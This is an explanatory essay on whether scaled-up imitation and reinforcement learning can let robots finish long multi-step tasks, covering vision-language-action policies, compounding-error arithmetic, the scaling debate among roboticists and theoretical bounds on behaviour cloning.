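# Can scaled-up imitation and reinforcement learning carry robots through long tasks?

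## The question and the terms it uses

Clearing a kitchen is a common test in robot learning, the branch of robotics in which machines learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules for every movement. In *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), a robot at the company Physical Intelligence has to put things in the fridge, wipe the counters, wash dishes with soap and running water, and place them in a drying rack. This takes many physical skills, since gripping a wet plate is very different from wiping a counter. Some steps must also happen in order, such as soaping a dish before rinsing it. For up to fifteen minutes, the robot has to keep track of what it has done, including whether a dish already has soap on it, whether both sides are clean and which cabinets are still open. Some attempts also fail. If the gripper comes down at the wrong height and misses a chopstick,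 the robot has to try again differently instead of repeating the same movement.

Trained robots now perform many such skills well one at a time, but they often fail at chores that require several in a row. Some researchers expect more data, larger models and more practice to solve this problem. Others think robots need explicit planning, better memory or a different way of learning. They disagree partly about robots and partly because people use words like "long" and "scaling" in several senses.

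### Policies and how they learn

A policy is a learned function that maps what a robot observes, and any instruction, to its next action. Given a picture of a mug and the words "pick up the mug", a policy outputs the next small movement of the gripper towards the handle. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) defines a policy similarly, but with a short sequence of future actions as the output.

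Imitation learning, or behavior cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. People usually supply these by steering the robot. In *LongBench* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an operator moved a "leader" arm while a second arm followed it, and the system logged camera images, robot states and actions twenty times a second. The team collected 100 demonstrations for each task. Training treats each logged image as an input and the action the person took next as the correct output.

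Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy to gain more reward, a number that scores how well it did. A four-legged robot might get reward for moving forward without falling, and over many trials its policy shifts towards the gaits that got more. This is online RL, in which the learner gathers new trials as it trains. Seohong Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* cites a robot dog that learned to walk from scratch in 20 minutes. That speed came from an "off-policy" method, which can reuse old trials many times. Most of RL's famous successes used "on-policy" methods, which need fresh trials from the current version of the policy. Park estimates that a real robot would take more than several months to generate as many trials as a language model's RL training uses, with a person beside it day and night to reset the scene.

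Offline RL learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without new trials. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. A warehouse, for example, might have logs of a million past grasps, each scored by whether the object ended up in the bin. Imitation learning could also use these logs, but it would copy failed and successful grasps alike, whereas offline RL can use the scores to learn to avoid the failures.

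Most of the robots in the current debate run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a typical one in *π0.5*. They took a network already trained on images and text from the web and trained it on robot demonstrations, adjusting its weights to make the recorded actions more probable given the images, joint positions and instruction at each moment. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training showed mobile robots doing household tasks, and the rest came from other robots and from the web.

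π0.5 sends 50 commands a second. Each is a list of 18 or 19 numbers that set target positions for two arms, their grippers and a torso lift, and target speeds for the wheeled base. Simple controllers track those targets, with no separate motion planner or collision check. The network uses a method called action chunking, in which it predicts several future actions at once and the robot executes some or all of them before taking a new observation.

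Before it produces any movement, π0.5 also produces a short phrase such as "pick up the plate". In symbols, the model splits its prediction in two:

π(actions, phrase | view, task) = π(actions | view, phrase) × π(phrase | view, task)

The right-hand factor selects a phrase describing what to do next, and the other factor turns that phrase into motion. One network computes both factors, and the overall task influences the motion only through the phrase.

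### Three meanings of "long"

A task's length is called its horizon, and researchers measure it in different units. Some count control steps, the individual commands to the motors. *RoboMemArena* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of tasks long-horizon if its recordings average more than 1,000 control steps; its own 26 simulated tasks average 1,076. The number of steps in a task depends heavily on how fast the controller runs. A thousand steps last 20 seconds at π0.5's rate of 50 commands a second, and 200 seconds on a robot that takes five commands a second. The longest π0.5 cleaning runs last 10 to 15 minutes, which is 30,000 commands or more.

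Others count subgoals, the separately checkable parts of a task, such as putting one object in its place. The simulated benchmark *LADDER* (2026) measures length this way, from one pick-and-place to ten, and keeps the scene and object sizes fixed so that the tasks differ mainly in length. The count depends on how a task is divided. *LADDER* counts no more than two subgoals in any task from the older benchmark LIBERO-Long. *LiLo-VLA* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts three to four skills in the typical LIBERO-Long task because it treats a pick and a place as separate skills.

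A task can also be long in the sense that the right action depends on something no longer in view. Two tasks in *LongBench*, stacking blocks and wiping a plate, are similar in length, with 8 phases each and averages of 692 and 651 control steps. When stacking, the robot can see from the stack what to do next, but when wiping, it has to remember how many times it has already wiped. *RMBench* (2026) points out that the tasks in LIBERO-Long do not require memory, because everything relevant stays visible throughout. In *RoboMemArena*, by contrast, 104 of the 151 subtasks require information from earlier, such as what the robot put in a drawer that is now shut.

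Torne and colleagues point out that many leading VLAs act on the current view alone. Such a policy cannot tell how many wipes it has made, so more demonstrations will not teach it to count them.

Planning, which means choosing a sequence of steps in advance, also needs to be distinguished from execution, which means carrying out a sequence that is already known. A robot has planned badly if it wipes the counter before clearing the plates off it, but dropping the third plate is a failure of execution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone by giving language models a table that paired words with numbers, then naming words one after another and asking for the running total. The task required no planning, but the models still went wrong as the list grew. A failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence of bad planning until someone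 has checked which step went wrong and why.

### What researchers scale

"Scaling" can mean adding demonstrations or adding variety, and one can increase without the other. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct samples the same for every version. Any difference between the versions therefore reflected the variety of homes rather than the volume of data.

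Model size is the number of adjustable weights. The VLA in *MEM* is small by the standards of language models, with about 4 billion weights in its backbone and 860 million more in the part that generates actions. Compute is the amount of calculation, either during training or while the robot acts. Practice is the robot's own trials, and it is the hardest of the three to expand because a physical robot cannot run faster than real time.

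Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* distinguishes two abilities that scaling might improve: "width", the ability to do more tasks, and "depth", the ability to do harder and longer ones. A policy that can fold towels gains width if it also learns to water plants, while one that can put away a single plate gains depth if it learns to clear the whole kitchen. Many scaling studies have shown gains in width, but those results do not establish whether scaling also improves depth.

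### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before, and any failure ends the task. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to a desired success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest task the robot can complete at that rate:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A step here can be a control step or a subgoal, provided *p* refers to the same unit.

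| Success per step | Steps at 50% task success | Steps at 90% task success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | about 10 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | about 105 |

When *p* is close to 1, the reachable length at 50% is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate per step. Cutting failures from one in a hundred steps to one in a thousand therefore makes the reachable length ten times greater, although success on a single step rises by less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small improvements on short tasks can hide large ones on long tasks. The right-hand column is less encouraging, because a robot that is 99% reliable at each step can complete only about ten steps if a household wants its kitchen clean nine times out of ten.

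The steps of a real task are rarely independent. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that whether a later step is possible depends on the physical state that earlier ones left behind. For example, a plate lying across the drying rack leaves no room for the next. *TempoFit* (2026) reports a small real-robot test in which π0.5, after training on the task, had to put three vegetables into a tray in sequence. It placed the first almost every time but completed the whole sequence in only 57.1% of about twenty trials, often stalling or repeating itself at the later stages. If the three steps were independent and equally hard, each would need a success rate of about 83% to match that result. Since the first step succeeded nearly 100% of the time, the later ones must have gone considerably worse. One reason steps get harder is compounding error, in which small mistakes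 grow as each one leads the robot into situations it handles worse.

Dependence between steps can also raise the chance of finishing. If half of all kitchens are easy, with *p* = 1, and half are awkward, with *p* = 0.98, the average *p* is still 0.99. But the robot finishes a 69-step task about 62% of the time instead of 50%, because the failures are concentrated in the awkward kitchens.

The assumption that one mistake ends the task is even less realistic, and dropping it greatly lengthens the tasks a robot can finish. If the robot notices every failure and can retry once with the same odds, a step that works 90% of the time now works 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²). The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of overall success rises from about 7 to 69, and a third try raises it to 693. These gains depend on detecting failures. If the robot detects only half of them, one retry raises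 the success rate per step to 94.5%, enough for about 12 steps.

Retries also help less when a failure has disturbed the scene or when the robot keeps failing in the same way, and some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be retried. Yang and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to handle disturbed scenes. After a failed pick, it locates the object again and repeats the attempt; after a failed place, it treats the object as lost and returns to the most recent pick. Repeated failure is partly a memory problem. When Torne and colleagues tested robots on fridges whose doors might open either way, a policy without memory had no record of which direction it had already tried.

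### The strict claim and the loose claim

People who believe scale will be enough make either a strict or a loose claim. The strict claim is that an end-to-end policy will master long tasks given only more data, model size, compute and practice. An end-to-end policy here is a single learned policy that receives the whole instruction, with no separate system choosing its subgoals. The loose claim is that scaled learned models will suffice, even if people arrange several of them into a planning system with an orchestrator, which picks subgoals or tools, checks results and decides whether to retry.

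*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same choice, between keeping the planning inside the VLA and having an agent system call VLAs as tools. *LADDER* compares the options on the same tasks. In some runs a policy receives the full instruction, and in others a vision-language model gives it one subgoal at a time.

Real robots do not always fit one category. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a spectrum from structured pipelines to fully learned systems in their textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, and note that combining the two is often valuable. π0.5 counts as end-to-end because it chooses its own subgoals within one network, even though people labelled the subgoals in its training data by hand. Lei and colleagues' system uses one model to plan and manage memory and another to move the arm, so its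 results bear on the loose claim. *LiLo-VLA* uses a conventional motion planner to move the gripper from one object to the next. Scaled learning did not produce that planner, so the system's successes only partly support even the loose claim. Memory is harder to classify. Giving a policy more past frames arguably just adds compute, while a purpose-built text memory like the one in *MEM* looks more like a change of design.

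If the strict claim is true, the loose one is too, but a robot that clears the kitchen under an orchestrator does not settle the strict claim. An end-to-end policy that fails today does not settle it either, because the claim is about what further scaling would achieve. Stronger evidence would come from whether, and how quickly, success on long tasks keeps rising with more data, larger models and more practice.

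## The arguments for and against relying on scale

Both sides rely heavily on precedent and analogy. At the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning, the most prominent debate was about whether training a large neural network on a very large dataset could solve robotics. Nishanth Kumar, a doctoral student at MIT, described the debate in IEEE Spectrum's *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?* (2024). The reason for optimism he heard most often was that the method had recently worked for language and computer vision, on problems that had seemed intractable three or four years earlier.

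### The case for scale

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019), supports this optimism with examples from 70 years of AI research. Sutton concludes that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search combined with self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Each time, Sutton argues, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from methods that used more computation.

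For a robot, built-in knowledge could be a geometric model of a cupboard or a rule for what to do after a missed grasp. Sutton warns against building in simple ideas about space and objects. If the pattern holds, a hand-built planner might improve a kitchen robot this year and hold it back later.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names two methods that keep improving with computation, search and learning. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, takes the essay to be about the success of data and end-to-end models. But a planner that compares thousands of possible action sequences is doing search, so the essay counts only against the hand-written description of the world that the planner uses. The essay doesn't clearly favour imitation either, because Sutton wants agents that can make discoveries for themselves, and a library of towel-folding demonstrations records what people have already discovered.

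A computer that knows the rules of Go can use extra computation to play more games, but a real robot has to gather experience in real time. *Teaching robots*, an article from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, adds that each attempt changes the starting conditions for the next. Cheaper computation therefore helps a robot only to the extent that simulations are accurate or useful recordings already exist.

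Another argument for scale, which bears more directly on long tasks, is that it helps robots learn to recover from mistakes. In May 2025, six roboticists at a conference in Atlanta debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation". According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake of MIT showed a two-armed robot that had learned to core and slice apples, adjusting its grip and cuts to each one. Tedrake said that with more demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers used to program by hand. One plausible reason is that people also make mistakes when they steer a robot, and the recordings show how they correct them. More demonstrations of more tasks would cover more kinds of mistakes.

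If recovery does improve with data, long tasks should benefit greatly, since reliable retries can multiply the number of steps a robot completes. But a robot slicing an apple can see its mistake at once, whereas one clearing a kitchen may have to work out that a drawer won't close because of a pan it put away five minutes ago. Tedrake's example does not test whether a robot can trace a problem back to an earlier mistake like this. MIT CSAIL also gives no success rates for smaller and larger datasets, so the example illustrates the claim that recovery improves with data but does not measure the effect.

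The debate is a poor guide to the speakers' beliefs. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (Grassmann, 2025) reports that each speaker had three minutes to defend an assigned side, then moved gradually towards their own opinions, and that all six respect hybrid approaches. Tedrake, on the data side, said that robotics will probably need both data and models. The motion was also narrower than the strict claim, which allows robots to learn from practice as well as from demonstrations. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the debate, concentrates on methods that learn from large sets of demonstrations.

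### What the analogy with language needs

Text on the web already contains the output that a language model has to produce, which is the next word. A cooking video shows a hand turning a pan, but not the forces and joint movements that a robot would need. Scientific American quotes Goldberg on how hard it is to recover detailed three-dimensional motion from flat images.

Language models also read and write the same tokens whatever the subject. *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, a talk given in Edmonton in May 2026, contrasts them with robots, whose actions depend on their grippers, their calibration and the friction of whatever they touch. Even a familiar movement can become a new control problem when a drawer handle is slightly different.

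*Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* (2026) also distinguishes two claims people make when they say that scaling works. The first is that average benchmark scores rise with data, model size and compute. The second is that scaling reliably produces much better performance in situations unlike the training data. The second needs to be true for home robots, because unfamiliar objects and layouts are normal in homes. According to the talk, the evidence for the second claim is much stronger in language than in robotics, with computer vision in between.

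For long tasks, the analogy also holds only if a policy can combine pieces it learned separately. A thousand hours of recordings can hold 180,000 demonstrations of a 20-second skill, but only 4,000 of a 15-minute kitchen cleaning. Ten chores can be done in more than 3.6 million orders if any order is allowed, so no dataset will show them all. Language models do produce sentences that nobody has written before, which is encouraging, but words don't physically get in each other's way as plates on a crowded counter do.

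Rodney Brooks, who founded several robot companies, questions the precedent set by the great successes of end-to-end learning. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that they depended on human engineering at the input. Speech recognisers received sound that engineers had already split into short frames and frequency bands. Image classifiers used convolution, which lets a network recognise a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Language models receive text already cut into tokens, with about 50,000 different ones for English.

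Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks build in convolution, so the two disagree less about the facts than about how much they matter. The precedent suggests that a little well-chosen structure and a lot of data can beat a lot of structure, but it doesn't show how much structure a robot needs. Leslie Kaelbling, an MIT roboticist who argued for models in Atlanta, treats this as the central question. According to Grassmann, she sees intelligence as a combination of data and "priors", or built-in assumptions, and asks what the trade-off between them should be.

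### Does a data shortage only slow things down?

Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which robots and their operators had collected in under a year. Goldberg concludes that, at current rates, it would take 100,000 years to produce a general-purpose robot trained on an amount of data comparable to the vision-language model's.

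That date assumes that collection never speeds up. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would gather 100,000 years of data in ten years. If the total instead started at one year's worth and doubled annually, it would pass 100,000 in the seventeenth year. The one-year figure is already out of date, but *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) still describes a severe shortage, especially of data on handling objects.

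Collecting data has also become cheaper. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, the roboticist Chris Paxton notes that a complete mobile robot kit with four low-cost arms sells for a little over $30,000, about the price of a single research arm some years earlier. Paxton used to favour planning and modular methods, but now expects data to solve robotics eventually. Paxton does not fully accept the strict claim, though, and thinks that human demonstrations will reach a limit, that robots will then have to improve by practising, and that future systems will still consist of modules, though trained ones.

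The 100,000-year target is uncertain because the size of a dataset depends on how one measures it. According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. LeCun counts the information reaching the child's eyes, while Goldberg counts the time a person would take to get through the training data, which is 25,000 times longer than the child has lived. Children also show that it's possible to learn many manual skills in a few years. A robot would need 100,000 years of data only if it learned about as inefficiently as today's large models.

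In the editorial, Goldberg regards the shortage as a delay, accepting that learned, general methods will eventually win and questioning only when. In the meantime, Goldberg recommends combining learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while doing it. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages.

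Paxton doubts that such data will carry over to other work. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that companies reach high success rates by narrowing the task, and that a robot learns little from this data about the next task. Ambi's robots did go from sorting packages to stacking them, which Goldberg calls a very different skill. But both jobs involve packages in a warehouse, and kitchen work differs from sorting much more than stacking does.

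A shortage of data is an argument against scaling only if collecting more could not fix it. Even a very large set of recordings might leave out something the task depends on. The data required might also grow faster with task length than anyone could collect it, depending on how well policies recombine what they know. *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* adds a third possibility, that the world is too large and changeable for any fixed dataset to cover. The talk proposes robots that keep learning in use. This still relies on scaling up experience, but according to the talk, ordinary RL after pretraining is probably not enough, because conditions keep changing.

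The strict claim doesn't specify a date or an amount of data. It would still be true if an end-to-end policy needed 100,000 years of recordings to clean a kitchen reliably, but it would have little practical use.

### Missing touch

Figure and Tesla, two companies building humanoid robots, have announced plans to train them on video of people doing tasks. Brooks thinks today's recordings leave out touch, which he considers essential. Engineers have long been able to record and replay sound and images, but he points out that they have nothing comparable for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure.

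To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a person takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the same person, with numb fingertips, fumbles several attempts and takes four times as long. The person eventually succeeds, so fingertip sensation was not strictly necessary. But the person could still feel forces elsewhere in the hand and had a lifetime of experience with touch, neither of which a policy trained on video would have.

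Brooks is objecting to the data companies are collecting, not to learning from data in general. He says success will probably require collecting the right data, and praises an MIT device that records touch from a robot hand while a person controls its fingers. If companies could gather such recordings in bulk, the problem would become more like the one Goldberg describes.

Brooks predicted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that the dexterity of deployable humanoids would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In July, he added in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter.

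These predictions are about individual skills, but they also matter for whole chores. If a chore has one delicate step that works half the time and allows no retry, it will fail at least half the time, however well the robot plans.

### Prediction and planning

LeCun has long argued that an agent should learn a world model, which predicts the outcome of each possible action, and then choose an action by comparing those outcomes. To show why prediction matters, the newsletter Understanding AI quotes Brian Machado, a robotics executive, who said that dancing is relatively easy for robots because "the floor doesn't do anything". Most useful work, by contrast, involves objects that move and change when the robot touches them.

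Prediction should matter more in long tasks, where an action's harmful effects may appear many steps later. But a world model that builds each prediction on the last can accumulate errors. As *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* notes, a model can also generate plausible-looking futures that are not good enough to control a robot. LeCun's proposal is compatible with scale, since a world model can be a large network trained on a lot of data. It conflicts with the strict claim if policies trained without this kind of planning cannot master long tasks.

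Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, also of MIT, put more weight on explicit models and planning. In the Atlanta debate, Kaelbling warned that without models, engineers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't". The two supervise Kumar, and with colleagues they built TiPToP, a planning system that needs no training on the user's robot. It takes a description of the robot's body, a stereo image and a plain-language instruction, and plans how to move the objects.

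A University of Pennsylvania group that had no part in developing TiPToP compared it with a version of π0.5 further trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. Woods reports in *Radically Accessible Robotics with MIT CSAIL PhD Student Nishanth Kumar* that the learned policy did better at quick, reactive grasping, while TiPToP did better when early decisions restricted later ones, as in packing a box. If a robot puts the small items in first, the large one may no longer fit. A planner can check for this before the robot moves anything.

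This advantage depends on having a good enough model of the objects. Daniela Rus, who argued for data in Atlanta, said that physics-based models work well in controlled settings but cannot capture tasks such as folding laundry. Kumar wants to combine planners with learned policies. At first, Kumar thought a "ChatGPT moment" for robots was three to five years away, but a few months later could imagine it within 18 months.

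Planners could help at first even if Sutton is right, but the improvement should shrink as the underlying policies get more data and practice. Researchers could test this by training policies at several scales and running each with and without the same planner, on tasks of increasing length.

Most of these people have not made explicit predictions about task length. The table sets out what their arguments imply.

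| Position | As tasks get longer | With more data | With an added planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict claim | Success falls, but larger-scale training keeps extending the length a robot can manage | Long tasks keep improving | Any gain shrinks as the policy improves |
| Goldberg | Success falls fastest in varied settings with little robot data | Large gains, but slow to arrive | Conventional engineering helps for years, until learned methods overtake it |
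| Brooks | Success falls as more steps require delicate handling | Little gain from video alone; more from touch data | Little gain where the robot's hands are the problem |
| LeCun | Success falls when a robot cannot predict the later effects of its actions | More gain if the data improves its predictions | Large gain if the predictions are accurate |
| Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez | Success falls most when early choices restrict later ones | Individual skills improve more than the choice of sequence | The gain lasts, and is largest when steps constrain one another |

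## How imitation errors grow with task length: the theory

A robot that learned from human demonstrations has to work in situations created by its own actions rather than the demonstrator's. If the gripper closes two centimetres off the centre of a plate, the plate tilts, and the camera image may look unlike anything in the demonstrations. The next action is less reliable as a result and can make the tilt worse. The formula *p*^*n* leaves out this compounding error.

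Under some assumptions, the damage from imitation errors need not grow with *H*, the horizon in control steps, but under others it grows exponentially. The growth to expect on a real robot therefore depends on which assumptions fit that robot.

### The quadratic bound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classical result in 2010. Suppose each of the *H* steps in a task receives a penalty between 0 (perfect) and 1 (worst possible). Suppose also that a policy imitating an expert picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert visits.

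Until its first mistake, the policy is in exactly the situation the expert would be in, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that, the demonstrations may offer no guidance, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. A first mistake at step 1 can cost *H*, one at step 2 can cost *H* − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

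ε × (*H* + (*H* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*H*(*H* + 1)/2

If ε is only the average error rate across steps, the mistakes may come early, when they do the most damage, and the bound rises to ε*H*². Either way, doubling the length of a task quadruples the potential loss, because the policy has twice as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake can affect twice as many steps.

With *H* = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, ε*H*² equals 1,000, which is the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. The typical loss can be smaller but still serious. If mistakes occur independently and the policy never recovers from one, it makes at least one mistake in 63% of runs and spoils an average of 368 steps across all runs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a milder example, in which a program predicts a sequence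 from its own previous outputs. An error makes the later outputs wrong too, until another error reverses it. The paper's formula gives about 284 wrong outputs in 1,000, compared with one if someone corrected the program after every output.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Many mistakes are easier to fix than this worst case allows, if the policy has learned how to fix them. Ross and colleagues developed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to teach this skill. DAgger first trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it attempt the task. The expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled situations to the original data, trains a new policy on the combined data, and repeats.

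Its guarantee depends on μ, the most steps the robot can lose through one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. μ might be a few steps for a badly aligned gripper, but it could be the rest of the task for a dropped glass.

The derivation of the bound starts with the expert performing all *H* steps. The learner then takes the first step before the expert takes over, then the first two, and so on until the learner performs every step. Each change replaces one expert action with a learner action, which adds cost only if the two actions differ. They differ with probability ε, and the extra cost is then at most μ. After *H* changes, the total extra cost is at most μ*H*ε.

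In the same example, μ*H*ε equals μ. If the expert can undo any mistake in five extra steps, the learner loses at most five steps on average over the 1,000-step task. If some mistakes are irreversible, μ can be as large as *H*, and the bound is again 1,000 steps.

However, ε now means the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. A policy that errs on 0.1% of the expert's states might err on 5% of its own, and DAgger is meant to lower the second figure. The guarantee covers the best policy found over a number of rounds roughly proportional to μ*H*, which could take a very long time on a physical robot. The labels are also awkward to collect, since a person has to say exactly how they would have moved an arm they weren't controlling. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, the person takes over and demonstrates a correction instead.

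### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

The quadratic bound made plain behavior cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behavior cloning can do much better under some conditions. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded action. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

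For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's average reward − policy's average reward ≤ 8*R* ln(2|Π|/δ)/*N*

Here *R* is the largest total reward for a run, *N* is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. *H* does not appear in the formula. Suppose a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training chooses from a million policies. With 95% confidence, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, but similar guarantees cover infinite sets of policies.

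The proof counts mistakes by run instead of by step. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in 10% of runs. Each demonstration then has a 10% chance of exposing the difference, so the candidate has less than one chance in 30,000 of matching 100 demonstrations perfectly. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of each run. It also doesn't depend on whether the expert or the policy is acting, because they follow the same path until they first disagree. A run with a disagreement loses at most *R*.

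The older calculation was too pessimistic because it combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. The average error per step is hardest to reduce when a policy goes wrong throughout a few runs. But a given average error does the most damage when the mistakes are spread over many runs, with one in each.

*N* counts complete demonstrations, so a task ten times as long still takes ten times as much of the operator's time. The result also needs several assumptions:

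- One of the available policies must match the expert. This fails if a person counts the wipes of a plate and the policy receives only the current image. If even the closest policy differs from the expert on a small fraction of steps, the loss from that mismatch can again grow with *H*.
- The policy must use the same parameters throughout the task, as nearly all learned robot policies do. With separate parameters for each step, there is more to learn in a longer task.
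- The total reward must stay bounded. If every step can earn up to 1, then *R* equals *H* and the loss can grow in proportion to the task's length, though this is still slower than *H*².

People also vary in how they do a task. When an expert acts partly at random, the upper bound on the loss shrinks only as 1/√*N*. If rewards also add up over the steps, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with *H*².

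Foster and colleagues tested the theory on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure walks, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They trained imitators on recordings of a neural-network expert, in runs of 50 to 500 steps. The imitators had the same architecture as the expert, so in principle they could copy it exactly. With the expert's total reward scaled to 1 at every length, the gap between the expert's reward and the imitators' stayed about the same in Walker2d as runs got longer. In Beamrider it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

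But walking for 500 steps requires the same gait as walking for 50, whereas a longer kitchen chore brings new objects and new skills. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the imitator did fall further behind the expert on longer sequences. Longer sequences make that task harder, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity rose with length, which would explain the growing gap.

 

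### Why motor commands are harder

A robot's commands are continuous numbers. If a person moved a joint to 0.5000 radians and the policy outputs 0.5003, the actions are practically the same but do not match exactly. The argument about whole runs works only if exact matches become likely. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner's average error can shrink in proportion to 1/*N* while its chance of a mismatch stays at 100%. Rounding the commands would allow exact matches, but the rounding errors could grow.

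They studied systems that look easy to control. Each is stable both without a controller and with the expert in control, which means the effect of a small push fades exponentially, like the motion of a ball settling in a bowl. They considered simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add the same randomness, if any, in every state.

Even in this setting, every learning method that returns a simple policy, including offline RL on the expert's recordings, fails on at least one system. On that system, the policy's error while acting is at least proportional to 1.05^*H* times the small error achievable on the expert's own states, up to a ceiling. At 5% growth per step, an error grows about 17,000-fold in 200 steps, so a hundredth of a millimetre becomes 17 centimetres. π0.5 sends 50 commands a second, so 200 steps take it four seconds. However, the 5% comes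 from a system designed to be difficult, not from measurements of a robot.

The proof's setup resembles learning to steer from recordings of someone driving perfectly straight. The recordings would look the same for a normal car and one with reversed steering, but a correction that steadies one makes the other swerve. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies a sideways error by 1.2 + *a* in the first system and by *a* − 0.95 in the second, where *a* is the policy's correction. The error shrinks in the first only if *a* is below −0.2, and in the second only if *a* is above −0.05. The best compromise, −0.125, makes the error grow by 7.5% per step in both.

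Richer policies can avoid this problem. A policy with memory can try a correction, observe the result and reverse it if necessary. In simulations of the difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary behavior cloning, and action chunking helped further. During ordinary training, error rose when the policy controlled the system, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

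Better data can also keep errors from growing exponentially with task length, even for simple policies. If the expert's states are well spread and vary smoothly in every direction, the demonstrations reveal the corrections that would otherwise be missing.

Some systems are unstable without control, like a broom balanced on a hand. On such systems, errors in the worst case double at every step, growing about a thousandfold in ten steps, regardless of the policy or learning method used on the expert's recordings. More demonstrations reduce the initial error, but the number needed to keep the final error small grows exponentially with the task's length.

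These results are compatible with those of Foster and colleagues, who assume that the learner can match the expert's actions exactly with high probability. That assumption is reasonable for words and button presses but not for precise motor commands. π0.5 produces both words and motor commands, first choosing a phrase such as "pick up the plate" and then generating the movement. Walker2d also has continuous actions, so its results show that errors can grow exponentially with such actions but don't have to.

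### Why action chunking helps

Executing several actions as a chunk, without looking in between, can stop a policy from reacting badly to its own errors. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially with task length when the system is stable without feedback from the policy. During each chunk, the effects of earlier errors fade before the policy can amplify them. Predicting many actions but executing only the first gives no such protection.

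Robot arms often meet the stability condition because low-level controllers pull them towards target positions. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the expert's movements while recording the actions the expert intended. A policy trained on both these recordings and clean demonstrations can learn to recover from errors without DAgger's repeated rounds of data collection.

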